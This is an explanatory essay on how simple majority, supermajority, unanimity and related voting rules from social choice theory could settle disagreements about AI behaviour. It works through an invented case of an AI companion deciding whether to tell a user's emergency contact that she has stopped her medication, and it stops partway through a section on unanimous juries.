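# Supermajority, consensus and weighted voting on how AI systems should behave

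## The question put to the vote, and simple majority as the baseline

People who disagree about how an AI system should act can decide by voting. Each member of a group votes on a change to the system's behaviour, called the *proposal*, and a rule the group accepted beforehand determines whether it passes. The *default* is the behaviour that stays in force if the proposal fails. Under simple majority, the most familiar rule, the proposal passes if more voters support it than oppose it. Other rules require two thirds of the votes or unanimity, let a minority block the proposal, or give some people's votes more weight. The same votes can pass a proposal under one rule and defeat it under another. Most knowledge of how these rules behave comes from social choice theory, the mathematical study of how individual preferences and judgments combine into group decisions.

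AI developers already combine people's views about behaviour, mostly without a vote. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. People pick the better of two answers to the same prompt, the developer fits a scoring function (a reward model) to many such choices, and training then pushes the AI system towards answers that score well. Where people disagree, the scoring function settles the disagreement by a rule that typically nobody has stated. A vote on a written proposal at least makes the disagreement visible. Such a vote addresses what *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) calls the normative problem of alignment, namely which constraints an AI system should observe. Getting the system to observe them is a separate, technical problem.

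### The companion and the emergency contact

Take an invented case, which will serve for every rule. An AI companion is a conversational system that a person confides in over months. One day a user mentions that she has stopped taking her prescribed medicine. The proposal is that the companion may tell her emergency contact. The default is that it keeps the confidence. A panel of 25 people votes 16 to 9 for the proposal, and the panel's members with a long-term illness vote very differently from the rest:

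| Panel members | For | Against |
|---|---|---|
| With a long-term illness (8) | 2 | 6 |
| Others (17) | 14 | 3 |
| Whole panel (25) | 16 | 9 |

In a wider survey of 1,000 people, 540 are for the proposal.

Under simple majority, the proposal passes on the panel with 64% and would pass in the survey with 54%, though some of that gap may be sampling error. It passes on the panel even though three quarters of the members with a long-term illness oppose it, and they are presumably the most likely to be in the user's position.

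### What voters can write on the ballot

A yes-or-no ballot suits one proposal set against one default, but someone has to reduce the question to those two options first. The companion could also urge the user to ring her doctor, or ask at the start whether she wants anyone told in such a case. With three or more options, voters need another kind of ballot. They can tick every option they find acceptable (an approval ballot), put the options in order (a ranking), or give each option a number, say from 0 to 10 (a rating ballot).

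Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, want a format that people find natural to fill in, that carries information about their preferences and values, and that developers can use to align a system. An open comment box is natural and informative, but developers could not align a system with the responses using the methods of 2024. Yes-or-no ballots are easy to use but carry little information. For example, the panel's 16 votes in favour may include people who would much rather have had the companion ask in advance.

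The ballot also doesn't determine how people's answers are combined. In an example from Conitzer and colleagues, three people honestly rate a response 3, 6 and 6, for an average of 5. If the first person wants the group's score closer to her own 3, she can write 0 instead and lower the average to 4. With the median, the score would be 6 either way, so exaggerating wouldn't help her. Simple majority between two options also gives voters no reason to be dishonest, because a vote for an option can never hurt it. With three or more options, every reasonable rule sometimes rewards a dishonest ballot.

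### Finding a right answer, or settling a disagreement

People hold votes for two reasons. They may think the question has a correct answer that a group will find more reliably than one person, or they may expect the disagreement to last and want a settlement that the losers can accept as fair because they had their say. Seth Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, calls these the "wise crowd" and "procedural" justifications and finds them in tension. Claiming that crowds get better results requires a standard of "better" that does not come from the crowd, and defenders of the procedural justification want to avoid imposing such a standard on everyone.

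If the vote was a search for the truth, the result is evidence that the nine panel members who voted no were mistaken, but if it was only a way to settle the disagreement, the result has no bearing on whether they were right.

The classic argument for the wisdom of crowds is a theorem that the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785. List, in *Social Choice Theory*, states it for a choice between two options, one of which is correct, and gives two assumptions. *Competence* means that each voter has the same probability, above one half, of picking the correct option. *Independence* means that, for a given correct answer, one voter being right doesn't change the probability that another is right. If both hold and the number of voters is odd, which rules out ties, the majority is more likely to be right than any single voter, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the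 group grows.

If three voters are each independently right with probability 0.6, all three are right with probability 0.6³ = 0.216, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.432, so the majority is right with probability 0.648. With 25 such voters, the probability rises to about 0.85. But if each voter is right only 40% of the time, a majority of 25 is right about 15% of the time, and adding more voters lowers that further.

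Both assumptions are demanding. The theorem can still hold with some dependence between votes, but List notes that if everyone follows a few opinion leaders, the group is no more reliable than a few independent people. A panel of 25 copies of one AI model would presumably be little more reliable than a single copy. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that independence and competence are in tension. A good briefing document, for example, could make every panel member better informed but also give them all the same errors.

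Moral questions raise a different difficulty, because the theorem requires a fact for voters to be right or wrong about. Steingrüber and his co-author Kevin Baum (not Seth Baum) point out that people often favour public votes on AI behaviour because they are unsure whether moral questions have objectively correct answers. Someone with that doubt cannot comfortably assume such answers in order to use the theorem. The theorem also gives no reason to prefer the public to specialists, since a defender of rule by experts can apply it to a panel of experts.

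The theorem could still apply to moral questions, as it does to a jury's, if there are moral facts and people judge them a little better than chance. But nobody can measure p without an independent way to know the right answers. For the companion, the theorem is probably most useful on the factual parts of the dispute, such as whether a call to the emergency contact gets users back on their medicine, or whether users stop confiding in a companion that makes such calls. People must also weigh keeping a confidence against a health risk, and the case for voting on that has to rest mainly on fairness.

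### May's theorem

A defence of simple majority that needs no moral facts came from May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*. Instead of asking which rule finds the truth, he wrote down conditions that a voting rule between two options ought to meet, and asked which rules meet them. There are four:

- *Anonymity*: the outcome does not depend on who cast which vote. If two panel members swapped ballots before handing them in, the result would be the same.
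- *Neutrality*: the rule treats both options alike and favours neither in advance, including the default. If every voter switched sides, the outcome would switch too.
- *Monotonicity*: extra support never turns a winning option into a losing one. May used a stronger form, positive responsiveness, which adds that if the options are tied and a voter moves towards one of them, that option wins.
- *Decisiveness*: the rule yields exactly one result for every possible combination of votes. A tie counts as a result, as the definition in Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, allows.

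May proved that simple majority is the only rule that meets all four conditions. The panel of 25 shows why. Decisiveness guarantees a result for every combination of votes, and anonymity means that only the number of votes on each side matters, so a rule is just a list of outcomes for 25–0, 24–1 and so on down to 0–25, with votes for the proposal given first. Suppose the default won at 13–12. The proposal would then have to win at 12–13, by neutrality. But if one voter then switched to the proposal, the split would become 13–12 and the proposal would lose, which violates monotonicity. Suppose instead that 13–12 were a tie. Then 12–13 would also be a tie, by neutrality, and one voter switching to the proposal would leave the tie unbroken, which violates positive responsiveness. So the proposal must win at 13–12. It must also win at every larger margin, by monotonicity, and the default must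 win in the mirror-image cases, by neutrality, which makes the rule simple majority.

The argument is shorter with an even number of voters. If 24 people split 12–12 and all of them switch sides, the count stays the same, so by neutrality the result must be a tie, and a single voter changing sides then breaks it. In practice, a tie on a proposal leaves the default in force, which is already a small departure from neutrality.

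Any rule other than simple majority must break at least one of the theorem's conditions, so anyone who proposes one can say which condition they give up and why. List works through the main cases. Giving voters unequal weights breaks anonymity. Requiring two thirds to replace the default breaks neutrality, though a presumption in favour of one side may justify this, as with the presumption of innocence in criminal courts. A rule under which neither option wins without two thirds keeps neutrality but breaks positive responsiveness. For the companion, neutrality seems the condition most open to challenge. A user who confided in the system under a promise of secrecy could fairly ask for more than a bare majority before that promise changes.

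List also presents a utilitarian case for simple majority. Each voter counts as 1 if she gets the outcome she voted for and 0 if she doesn't. On the panel, passing the proposal satisfies 16 people and rejecting it satisfies 9, and simple majority always picks the outcome that satisfies more people. This case assumes that every voter has the same amount at stake, which is hard to believe when one member takes daily medicine and another takes none.

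### Three or more options

Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that any voting rule meeting three conditions makes one voter a dictator, whose preference between any two options becomes the group's preference whatever the others want. The rule must turn every possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one consistent group ranking, put one option above another whenever all voters do, and compare any two options only by how voters rank those two.

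Mishra concludes in *AI Alignment and Social Choice* (2023) that no unique voting rule can train AI systems on human feedback while treating everyone who gives feedback equally. This is a fair warning against searching for a perfect rule, but it does not apply to a yes-or-no vote on one proposal, where there are only two options. Even for three or more options, Conitzer and colleagues draw the milder lesson that many rules without a dictator are available if the comparison of two options can depend partly on how voters rank the others.

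These rules can each choose a different winner from the same ballots. In an example by Conitzer and colleagues, 23 people rank options A, B and C. Four rank them ABC, four ACB, nine BCA, four CAB and two CBA. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place and one for each second, and C wins with 25 points to B's 24 and A's 20. Instant run-off removes the option with the fewest first places, which is C, and passes its six votes to those voters' next choices, so A beats B by 12 to 11. The ranked-pairs method compares the options two at a time. A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so the majorities form a cycle. The method discards the narrowest of those victories, A's over B, and B wins.

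The way organisers list the options can also change the result. Say 52% of voters want the companion to tell the emergency contact and 48% want it to stay silent. If the organisers list "tell by phone" and "tell by text message" as separate options, the 52% may split into 26% and 26%, and silence wins under a rule that counts only first choices. Conitzer and colleagues use a similar example about a restaurant with two floors. A voting rule is *independent of clones* if near-copies of an option cannot change the result in this way, and the Borda count badly fails that test.

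### Moral choices that come before the vote

Seth Baum's paper mainly argues that a vote does not spare the developers of an AI system from taking moral positions of their own. Society holds no single view, he argues, and its views can be summarized in many ways. The result depends on three earlier decisions: *standing* (whose views count), *measurement* (how to find out what those people think) and *aggregation* (how to combine the answers). Developers cannot leave these decisions to the vote itself, because someone must first decide who votes on them and how. For example, women in the United States and elsewhere first got the vote when men voted to give it to them.

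His examples suggest that decisions about standing, measurement and aggregation can matter more than the voting itself. If a self-driving car learns its habits only from its passengers, it may drive fast and pollute more, because the views of people outside the car don't count. On measurement, he cites a review of 41 studies of how much people discount the future. Their estimates run from −6% a year to infinity, partly because the studies used different procedures. He also describes an environmentalist who drives fast. A system that watches her drive will learn the opposite lesson from one that asks her how people ought to drive. His example for aggregation is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that learned from whoever talked to it on Twitter. A few very persistent users taught it obscenities that many others did not want, and one vote per person might have given a better result.

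All three decisions arise for the companion. If only the eight members with a long-term illness have standing, the proposal fails 6 to 2. Some people may answer differently if asked whether a companion may tell *their own* emergency contact, instead of users' contacts in general. Aggregation is the choice among voting rules.

Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025) extend the argument in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*. They argue that collecting people's preferences only moves the moral reasoning elsewhere, often where it is harder to see. They also doubt that anonymity is always a virtue, since a person's background and experience can bear on a moral question. And they revive the economist Amartya Sen's condition that some matters belong to the individual and no group should decide them. One could hold, on that basis, that the user in the example should alone choose whether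 her companion may ever speak to her emergency contact, and that no group should vote on it, whether it has 25 members or 1,000.

Baum and Slavkovik present this as a disagreement with Conitzer and colleagues, who wrote a year earlier and do not discuss Seth Baum's paper, but whose own paper contains a kind of reply. Conitzer and colleagues treat who gives feedback, in what format and under which rule as open questions, and they propose to answer them transparently. In one of their designs, several people rank the same set of AI responses, a named rule merges the rankings into one, and the system trains on the merged ranking. Anyone can then look up the rule and object to it. Baum and Slavkovik press them on anonymity, but Conitzer and colleagues treat that too as a norm whose place in AI development needs discussion.

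Halpern and colleagues' result about ordinary training on pairwise comparisons shows what happens without such openness. Under idealised conditions (unlimited data, and a reward model free to give each response any score), the most common method ranks responses exactly by their Borda scores. It therefore favours answers that most people find acceptable and marks down answers that some love and others hate. If developers first reduce each comparison to its majority verdict, as many do, the method instead follows Copeland's rule, which ranks responses by how many head-to-head contests they win. Few people who prepare the data that way would call it a change of voting system, and it took social choice theory to identify it as one. This is good evidence for the reply.

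The reply works better for aggregation than for standing. As List explains, theorists define an aggregation rule for a fixed set of voters and a fixed question, so May's theorem takes the 25 panel members as given and cannot be used to choose between the panel, its eight members with a long-term illness and the 1,000 people in the survey. Conitzer and colleagues point to methods for drawing a representative group once someone has decided whom it should represent. That decision is a moral one, and Seth Baum's argument about it seems right.

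## Supermajority: raising the share of votes a proposal needs

People who think a user's trust should rest on more than a bare majority usually ask for a *supermajority rule*. A voting rule's *threshold* is the share of votes a proposal needs to pass. Under a supermajority rule, the threshold is more than half but less than all of the votes, commonly three fifths, two thirds or three quarters. The Third Lateran Council adopted a supermajority rule for electing popes in 1179, and the US Constitution requires two thirds of the Senate for a treaty.

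The companion proposal fails on the panel because it has 16 of 25 votes and a two-thirds majority requires 17. It also falls short in the survey, where it would need 667 of 1,000 and has 540.

A two-thirds threshold means that a proposal needs at least twice as many votes for as against. Usually only votes cast count, which can change the result on a small panel. Suppose a 25-member panel is split 16 to 9 in favour of a proposal. If one opponent misses the meeting, the proposal has 16 votes out of 24, exactly two thirds, and passes. If the rule counts all 25 members instead, the proposal still needs 17 votes, so an absence has the same effect as a vote against. Organisers should decide which rule applies before anyone votes.

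### What the rule keeps and what it gives up

A threshold rule keeps anonymity and monotonicity but gives up neutrality because it favors the default. If every panel member had voted the other way, the count would have been 9–16 instead of 16–9, and the default would still have won.

Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, prove a general theorem which implies that, for a single yes-or-no proposal, any anonymous and monotonic rule under which the proposal can either pass or fail must be a threshold rule. Anyone who accepts anonymity and monotonicity therefore only has to choose the threshold. On the panel, it can be any whole number from 1 to 25, and only 13 also makes the rule neutral.

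### Who sets the default

Suppose that, since its launch, the companion has told emergency contacts when users stop taking their medicine, and someone now proposes that it keep this private. The panel members' views haven't changed, so nine support the proposal and 16 oppose it. It fails, and the companion continues to tell contacts.

| Votes needed, of 25 | If silence is the default | If telling is the default |
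|---|---|---|
| 13 | Companion tells | Companion tells |
| 17 | Companion stays silent | Companion tells |

With a threshold of 17, the panel can override either default only if at least 17 members oppose it. If 9 to 16 members favour telling, the default applies. In the survey of 1,000, it applies if 334 to 666 people favour telling. Whoever sets the default therefore in effect decides every question on which neither side has a two-thirds majority.

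In a legislature, the default is normally the existing law, which an earlier legislature passed, but an AI system's default is often just what its training produced. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell showed in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that the usual training on pairwise comparisons amounts to a Borda count under idealised conditions. If the companion's silence came from such training, a two-thirds rule would protect the result of a vote that nobody knew was taking place. The developer can also change the default between votes by releasing a new version.

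Organisers could borrow the default from a human role, but the answer depends on the role, since a doctor would normally keep the confidence and a worried friend might ring the emergency contact. Organisers could also choose whichever behaviour is easier to undo. That seems to be silence, because the companion can speak later but cannot take back what it has told, although silence also becomes irreversible if the user falls seriously ill in the meantime. A third possibility is to let a simple majority set the default once and require two thirds for later changes. On the panel, this would make telling the default by 16 to 9, and going back to silence would then take 17 votes. This gives the default some democratic standing, but it also means a 13–12 vote on the first day could bind the panel for years.

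### How a high threshold removes cycles

The ranked-pairs example in the previous section contained a cycle, in which majorities preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. A standing panel that can reopen questions could go round such a cycle indefinitely, and the behaviour it chose would depend on when the voting stopped.

A two-thirds threshold does not always prevent this. Suppose one panel member is away, and the other 24 form three blocs of eight. They are choosing among *silence*, *urging* (the companion presses the user to call her doctor but tells nobody) and *telling* the emergency contact.

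| Bloc of eight | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puts health first | Telling | Urging | Silence |
| Wants a gentle response | Urging | Silence | Telling |
| Thinks nagging drives users away | Silence | Telling | Urging |

If silence is the default, a proposal to replace it with urging gets 16 of 24 votes, exactly two thirds. A proposal to move from urging to telling also gets 16, as does a proposal to return from telling to silence. Each proposal meets the threshold, so the three votes together return the panel to silence.

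If the panel needed 17 of the 24 votes, none of the three proposals would pass. With all 25 members present, two thirds rounds up to 17, a threshold at which no combination of rankings can produce a cycle among three options.

The reason is a counting argument that works for any number of options. Suppose *k* options form a cycle, so that the group makes *k* comparisons which lead back to the start. A voter with a consistent ranking of her own cannot agree with all of them, so she opposes at least one. Together, *n* voters cast at least *n* opposing votes, spread over *k* comparisons. At least one comparison must meet *n/k* opponents or more, which leaves it at most *n − n/k* supporters. A threshold above *n − n/k* votes, or a share above (*k* − 1)/*k*, rules the cycle out. A lower threshold doesn't always, because *k* equal blocs with rotated rankings, like the three above, give every comparison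 exactly that share. Craven proved the sufficiency of this condition in 1971, and Ferejohn and Grether in 1974. For the panel of 25 it gives:

| Options on the table | Votes needed to rule out cycles |
|---|---|
| 2 | 13 |
| 3 | 17 |
| 4 | 19 |
| 5 | 21 |
| 10 | 23 |
| 25 | 25 |

The game theorist Kenjiro Nakamura found a more general form of the condition in 1979. A winning coalition is a group of voters that can pass a proposal on its own. The *Nakamura number* of a rule is the smallest number of winning coalitions that have no member in common. If a proposal needs 17 of 25 votes, each winning coalition leaves out at most eight members. Three coalitions leave out at most 24, so at least one member belongs to all three. Four can leave out all 25, so the Nakamura number is 4.

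Nakamura proved that a rule leaves at least one option unbeaten, whatever the voters' rankings, if and only if there are fewer options than the rule's Nakamura number. The threshold of 17 therefore guarantees an unbeaten option with up to three options, while simple majority, whose Nakamura number is 3, guarantees one with only two. A unanimity rule, where the only winning coalition is the whole panel, guarantees one with any number of options. Because Nakamura's condition depends only on which coalitions can win, it also covers rules that give voters unequal weights or individual vetoes.

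A high threshold ends the cycle, but it does not reconcile the three blocs. If a proposal needs 17 votes, none of the three options can beat another, so whichever is the default stays.

### The 64% result

Many questions about AI behaviour are matters of degree, such as how serious the risk must be before the companion speaks, how long it waits, and how much it reveals. These questions have infinitely many possible answers, so the formula above would require unanimity. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that a lower threshold guarantees an unbeaten option if voters' preferences are continuous and convex, meaning roughly that small changes matter little and that people don't prefer extremes to mixtures of them. For a question with *d* dimensions, that threshold is *d*/(*d* + 1), and no lower one always works. It is 75%, or 19 of 25 votes, for the three dimensions above, and 90% for nine.

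Caplin and Nalebuff (1988), in *On 64%-Majority Rule*, found that 64% is enough for any number of dimensions if the voters' attitudes are sufficiently similar. They assume two things:

- *Individual preferences.* In the simplest version, each voter has an ideal point, and of any two options she prefers the nearer one.
- *The distribution of voters.* The density of ideal points is concave. Halfway between any two places in the range of opinion, voters are at least as thick on the ground as the average of those two places. Opinion therefore has a single central hump.

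Under these conditions, no proposal can win 64% of the vote against the mean voter's favourite option, which is the average of all voters' favourites. This extends a theorem Duncan Black published in 1948 for questions with one dimension. He showed that if each voter likes options less the further they are from her own favourite, the median voter's favourite beats every alternative by simple majority.

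The proof is geometric. When a proposal competes with the mean voter's favourite, a straight cut through the range of opinion separates everyone who prefers the proposal from the mean point. The proposal's share of the vote therefore cannot exceed the largest share of voters that such a cut can separate from their own average. When voters are spread evenly over a triangle, that share is 5/9, or about 56%. It can grow with the number of dimensions, but it never exceeds 1 − 1/*e*, or about 63.2%, which rounds up to 64%. Caplin and Nalebuff (1991) later proved the result under much weaker conditions, which allow, for example, bell-shaped distributions of opinion.

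The panel's 16 votes of 25 are exactly 64%, so the proposal would pass under this threshold and fail at two thirds. But the theorem doesn't justify passing it, because it describes large populations with smooth distributions of opinion, and the companion case probably violates both assumptions. The split between members with a long-term illness and the rest suggests that opinion has two peaks. Someone who thinks any disclosure without consent is wrong also isn't judging proposals by their distance from an ideal point. The result is most useful on questions of degree where opinion clusters around a middle, such as how many days the companion should wait before raising the subject again.

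### Principles that depend on one another

A developer may also ask a panel to vote on a list of linked principles, and the majority decisions can then contradict each other even when no individual voter is inconsistent. Suppose the developer has already set a rule that the companion tells the emergency contact if and only if the user is at serious risk and disclosure would help. The panel now holds a new vote on one user's case.

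| Panel members | At serious risk? | Would disclosure help? | Disclose? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | Yes | No | No |
| 7 | No | Yes | No |
| Votes for "yes" | 18 | 17 | 10 |

Although each member's answers fit the rule, the panel's majority answers break it. The panel finds by 18 to 7 that the user is at serious risk, by 17 to 8 that disclosure would help, and by 15 to 10 that the companion should not disclose. This is the *discursive dilemma*. Dietrich and List give the example of a three-member government in which majorities hold that a country has no weapons of mass destruction, that action is right if and only if it has such weapons, and that action is right.

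A high enough threshold also prevents contradictions here, by the same counting argument as for cycles. A set of statements is *minimally inconsistent* if they cannot all be true together but dropping any one removes the contradiction. Let *z* be the size of the largest such set among the statements on the ballot and their negations. Dietrich and List prove that a common threshold for all these statements guarantees consistent results exactly when it is above *n − n/z* votes. The earlier condition for cycles is a special case, since a cycle among *k* options is a minimally inconsistent set of *k* comparisons.

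For the companion, the largest set is "at serious risk", "disclosure would help" and "do not disclose", so *z* is 3 and the threshold must be 17. If the panel also votes on the rule itself, the largest set has four propositions and the threshold rises to 19. Eighteen votes would not be enough. Seven panel members might deny the risk, six deny that disclosure would help, six reject the rule, and the other six accept all three and want disclosure. Then 18 would accept the risk, 19 would accept that disclosure would help, 19 would accept the rule, and 19 would oppose disclosure. With a threshold of 18, all four propositions would pass even though they are inconsistent. As the panel votes on more steps of its reasoning, the threshold must move closer to unanimity.

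A supermajority rule leaves some questions unanswered. With a threshold of 17 votes, the panel in the table accepts that the user is at serious risk and that disclosure would help, but it reaches no decision on disclosure, which gets 10 votes for and 15 against. The panel's results no longer contradict each other, but it fails to draw the conclusion that follows from them. Dietrich and List show that when the largest minimally inconsistent set has three or more statements, unanimity is the only common threshold that always avoids such a failure. The companion still has to act when the user next writes, so it follows the default on every unanswered question.

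Thresholds can also differ between statements. The thresholds for each minimally inconsistent set must then add up to more than *n*(*s* − 1), where *s* is the number of statements in the set. If the panel must also answer every question, only one set of thresholds meets these conditions for the companion with its fixed rule. The panel accepts each of the risk, the help and the disclosure only if all 25 members accept it, and rejects it if even one member rejects it. Dietrich and List reach a similar scheme for a variant of their weapons example and call it "a questionable aggregation rule".

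A panel can avoid contradictions by voting on the questions in sequence and letting earlier answers bind later ones, but the outcome then depends on the order. If the panel first votes by simple majority on whether the user is at serious risk and whether disclosure would help, disclosure follows. If it votes on disclosure first, it decides against it, and once it also accepts that the user is at serious risk, it must conclude that disclosure wouldn't help. In that order, reluctance to disclose decides a question of fact, which seems a good reason to vote on the facts first.

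A threshold of 17 solves only part of the problem. According to Dietrich and List, the order of the votes can then no longer turn a yes into a no. It can still leave a question unanswered that would otherwise get a yes. If members vote on the facts first, disclosure follows from them, but if they vote on disclosure first, that question stays open. If silence is the default, the two orders still produce opposite behaviour. Voters can also exploit this. When the facts come first, any one of the seven members who deny the risk could prevent disclosure by also voting, against her own judgment, that it would not help. Only 16 members would then vote that it would help, one fewer than required.

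### Choosing the threshold

Avoiding cycles and contradictions requires a minimum threshold when people vote on several options or statements. A simple majority is enough to avoid them when a single proposal is put against a single default, so a higher threshold needs a different justification.

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock proposed a way to choose the threshold in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). A person deciding which rule to live under expects two kinds of cost. *External costs* are what she suffers when the group takes decisions against her interests, and they fall as the threshold rises, reaching zero when nothing can pass without her. *Decision-making costs* are the time and bargaining needed to find enough votes, and they rise with the threshold. She should prefer the threshold that minimizes their sum. Buchanan and Tullock saw no reason for that threshold to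 be one half, or to be the same for every kind of decision.

Deciding whether a companion may reveal what a user has told it imposes high external costs on some people, and a panel of 25 can bargain fairly easily, so their account seems to favour a high threshold. A panel of AI models could bargain even more easily. But the external costs in their account come from what the group does, and someone can suffer just as much from what it fails to do. A user who collapses because her companion kept quiet is harmed by the default. Simple majority does best in the utilitarian calculation that List presents, where losing a vote is equally bad for everyone, whichever side they are on.

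Supermajorities make more sense when wrongly adopting a proposal would do more harm than wrongly rejecting it. If the proposal is factually right or wrong, as Condorcet's theorem assumes, it is possible to calculate how much more harm would justify a given threshold. Suppose that voters are independent, that each is right with probability 0.6, and that before the vote the proposal is as likely to be right as wrong. Each vote for it then multiplies the odds that it is right by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5, and each vote against divides them by 1.5. The panel's 16–9 vote has a margin of seven, so the odds are 1.5⁷, or about 17 to 1. A 17–8 vote gives odds of about 38 to 1. Requiring 17 votes is therefore right only if wrongly adopting a proposal does between 17 and 38 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting it.

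That ratio is high for the companion, and wrongly keeping silent may be the more harmful error. If it were five times as harmful as wrongly telling, the same calculation would let the proposal pass with 11 of 25 votes. Unequal harm is a reason to protect whichever behaviour does less harm when it is mistaken, and there is no particular reason to assume that this is the default.

The calculation also gives a required margin in votes rather than a share. With 1,000 voters of the same kind, a margin of eight (504 to 496) would already give odds of about 26 to 1, although it is barely more than half the vote. The survey's 540 to 460 would give odds above a hundred trillion to one, which is not believable, probably because the calculation assumes that voters judge independently. A fixed share such as two thirds may be a sensible precaution against shared errors, but this model provides no basis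 for choosing the share.

A threshold also affects what people put to the vote. *Strategic Voting over Strategic Proposals* (2014) points out that earlier research on voters with different information judged majority rule better than unanimity by looking only at whether a given proposal passes. Someone who needs 17 votes will draft a different proposal from someone who needs 13. The developer might, for instance, limit disclosure to users who agreed to it when they signed up, which could win over some of the nine opponents. If a high threshold improves proposals in this way, it may do more good than the number of blocked proposals suggests. But the drafter may instead seek the 17 votes with a text so vague that each voter can interpret it differently.

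If a simple majority can change the voting rule, a two-thirds threshold protects the default only until its opponents notice that they can lower it. On the panel, the 16 members who want the companion to tell could vote 16 to 9 to lower the threshold from 17 to 13, then pass their proposal by the same count.

In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barberà and Jackson describe a constitution as two voting rules, possibly the same, one for ordinary business and one for changing the constitution. A constitution is *self-stable* if the society, voting under its amendment rule, would not change it, and they argue that only self-stable constitutions will endure. In their model, people judge a voting rule by the decisions they expect it to produce, without a particular proposal in mind. They find that self-stable constitutions always exist, but that in many societies none of them uses the same rule for ordinary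 business and for amendments.

For an AI panel, this suggests writing down two thresholds and choosing both before anyone knows what the first proposal will be. Requiring 17 votes to amend would stop the 16 from lowering the threshold for proposals, even if that threshold had been a mistake. In most cases today, the developer can replace the whole procedure without any vote, so a panel's constitution is only as stable as the developer's commitment to it.

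### Schwartzberg's objection

The political theorist Melissa Schwartzberg makes the fullest case against supermajority rules in *Counting the Many* (2014). She objects that they entrench existing arrangements and fail to give equal respect to each voter's judgment. On the panel, nine people who want silence prevail over 16 who want the opposite because the companion already stays silent. Those who chose the existing arrangement were as fallible as the people who now want to change it, so the possibility of error is no reason to favour the older decision.

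A supermajority rule helps any minority that is large enough and prefers the default, whether or not it is among those that most need protection. The US Democratic Party required two thirds of convention delegates for a presidential nomination from 1832 to 1936, and after the Civil War that gave southern Democrats an effective veto over nominees. The political scientist Anthony McGann makes the same point about the US Senate, where opponents of civil rights for racial minorities blocked change by relying on the supermajority needed to end debate. A minority that wants change needs more allies under a two-thirds rule than under simple majority. Even a minority that prefers the default may be too small to benefit. The panel's eight members with a long-term illness could not block a proposal that all 17 other members supported.

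Defenders reply that the rule favors the default option, not particular people. Every panel member has one vote, and someone who wants to overturn the default today may want to keep it next year. This is partly right, but it assumes that people change sides, and those who benefit from an arrangement tend to go on liking it. Defenders have a stronger argument when they point out that users rely on the existing rule. Users confided in the companion because it kept confidences, and they would have little reason to trust it with secrets if a shift of a few votes could change that. James Madison opposed supermajorities for ordinary laws because they would give power to the minority, but he accepted that they might hinder hasty and biased measures.

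A supermajority threshold can also make a panel less likely to pass a proposal just because of who happened to be selected. If the public were evenly split on a proposal and a panel of 25 were a random sample of it, 13 or more members would favour the proposal half the time, but 17 or more would do so only about 5% of the time. This is a reason to set a higher threshold for a small panel that represents many people, but not for a vote of the whole public.

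Schwartzberg would rather slow majorities down than let minorities stop them, by using procedures that make a majority deliberate and confirm its decision over time. The panel could vote on the companion, wait six months while the developer runs a trial with volunteers, and vote again, with 13 votes sufficient each time. That would guard against haste about as well as a two-thirds rule does and would give the nine opponents time to persuade four of the 16 supporters.

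It would not by itself protect users who have already confided something, but a supermajority also protects them poorly, since 17 votes can still break the promise. The developer could protect them directly by applying any change only to what users say after it takes effect. Much of the argument from reliance would then no longer apply, so the case for requiring two thirds on the companion is weaker than it first looks. The case for two thirds is stronger where a change cannot avoid affecting past users, and where the default was chosen in an earlier vote.

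## Consensus: unanimity, absence of objection, and agreement across groups

"Consensus" can mean at least three things: every voter supports the proposal, nobody has a valid objection left, or most people in each affected group support it. The companion proposal has 16 of the panel's 25 votes, so it is not unanimous. It also lacks agreement across groups, since only two of the eight members with a long-term illness support it. The count does not record the nine opponents' reasons, so we cannot tell from it whether any valid objection remains.

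### Unanimity

Under a *unanimity rule*, a proposal passes only if every voter supports it, so any member can block a change. For example, a panel member with a long-term illness would know that the companion cannot start telling emergency contacts unless she agrees.

The guarantee covers only changes to the default, which stays in place unless all 25 members agree to change it. If 24 members want the companion to tell and one does not, it stays silent, so one member overrides the other 24.

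Unanimity can be unlikely even when each member is very likely to agree. If each of 25 members supports a proposal with probability 0.95, independently of the others, all of them support it only 28% of the time. With 1,000 members and a probability of 0.99, a vote is unanimous about once in 23,000 times.

Each member can also demand something in return for her vote. Someone with no strong view on the companion could hold out until the others back a different change she wants. In the Polish–Lithuanian parliament, from 1652 until the constitution of 1791, a single deputy could end a session and void its laws, and foreign powers bribed deputies to do so.

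In *Group Size and Decision Rules in Legislative Bargaining*, Luis Miller and Christoph Vanberg (2015) compared unanimity with majority rule in an experiment where groups divided a sum of money. One member, chosen at random, proposed a division, and the group voted on it. If the proposal failed, the sum shrank and the group tried again. First proposals failed more often under unanimity, so groups lost more money to delay. This was partly because more people had to agree, and partly because many participants refused any offer below an equal share, and under unanimity one refusal blocks a proposal. Under majority rule, however, a proposer in these games needs only a majority and can leave everyone else with nothing.

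The result probably also applies to a panel whose members can trade amendments. It applies less well to a member who thinks breaking a confidence is always wrong, because she would not change her vote for a larger share of anything.

### Why unanimous juries may convict more innocent people

Criminal courts often require unanimity to protect the innocent, on the reasoning that 12 jurors will rarely all make the same mistake. Feddersen and Pesendorfer (1998), in *Convicting the Innocent*, argued that this reasoning fails if jurors vote strategically.

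In their model, each juror has one private piece of evidence, which is equally likely to be correct for every juror. All jurors want the correct verdict, and they vote once without talking. When conviction must be unanimous, a juror's vote changes the verdict only if all the others vote to convict, so she should vote as if they have. If the others follow their own evidence, their 11 votes to convict far outweigh her one piece of evidence of innocence, and she should vote to convict too. But if everyone reasoned this way, votes to convict would carry no information, and she would have no reason to defer to them. In equilibrium, where no juror could do better by voting differently, a juror with evidence of innocence votes to convict some of the time.

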